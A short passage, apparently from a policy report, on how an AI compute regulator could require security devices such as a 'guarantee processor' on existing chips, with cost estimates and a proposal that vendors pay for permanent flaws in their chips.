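The regulator could also require owners to fit a separate security device, such as a guarantee processor, to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could probably design and test one version of such a processor in under two years. Until it was ready, the regulator would depend mostly on inspectors.

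If extra inspections and new devices cost $1,000 a chip, the total for 200,000 chips would be $200 million. As a condition of certification, the regulator could require each vendor to pay these costs for permanent flaws in its own chips. Vendors would then have a financial reason to keep permanent code small and to include a backup way to replace keys.
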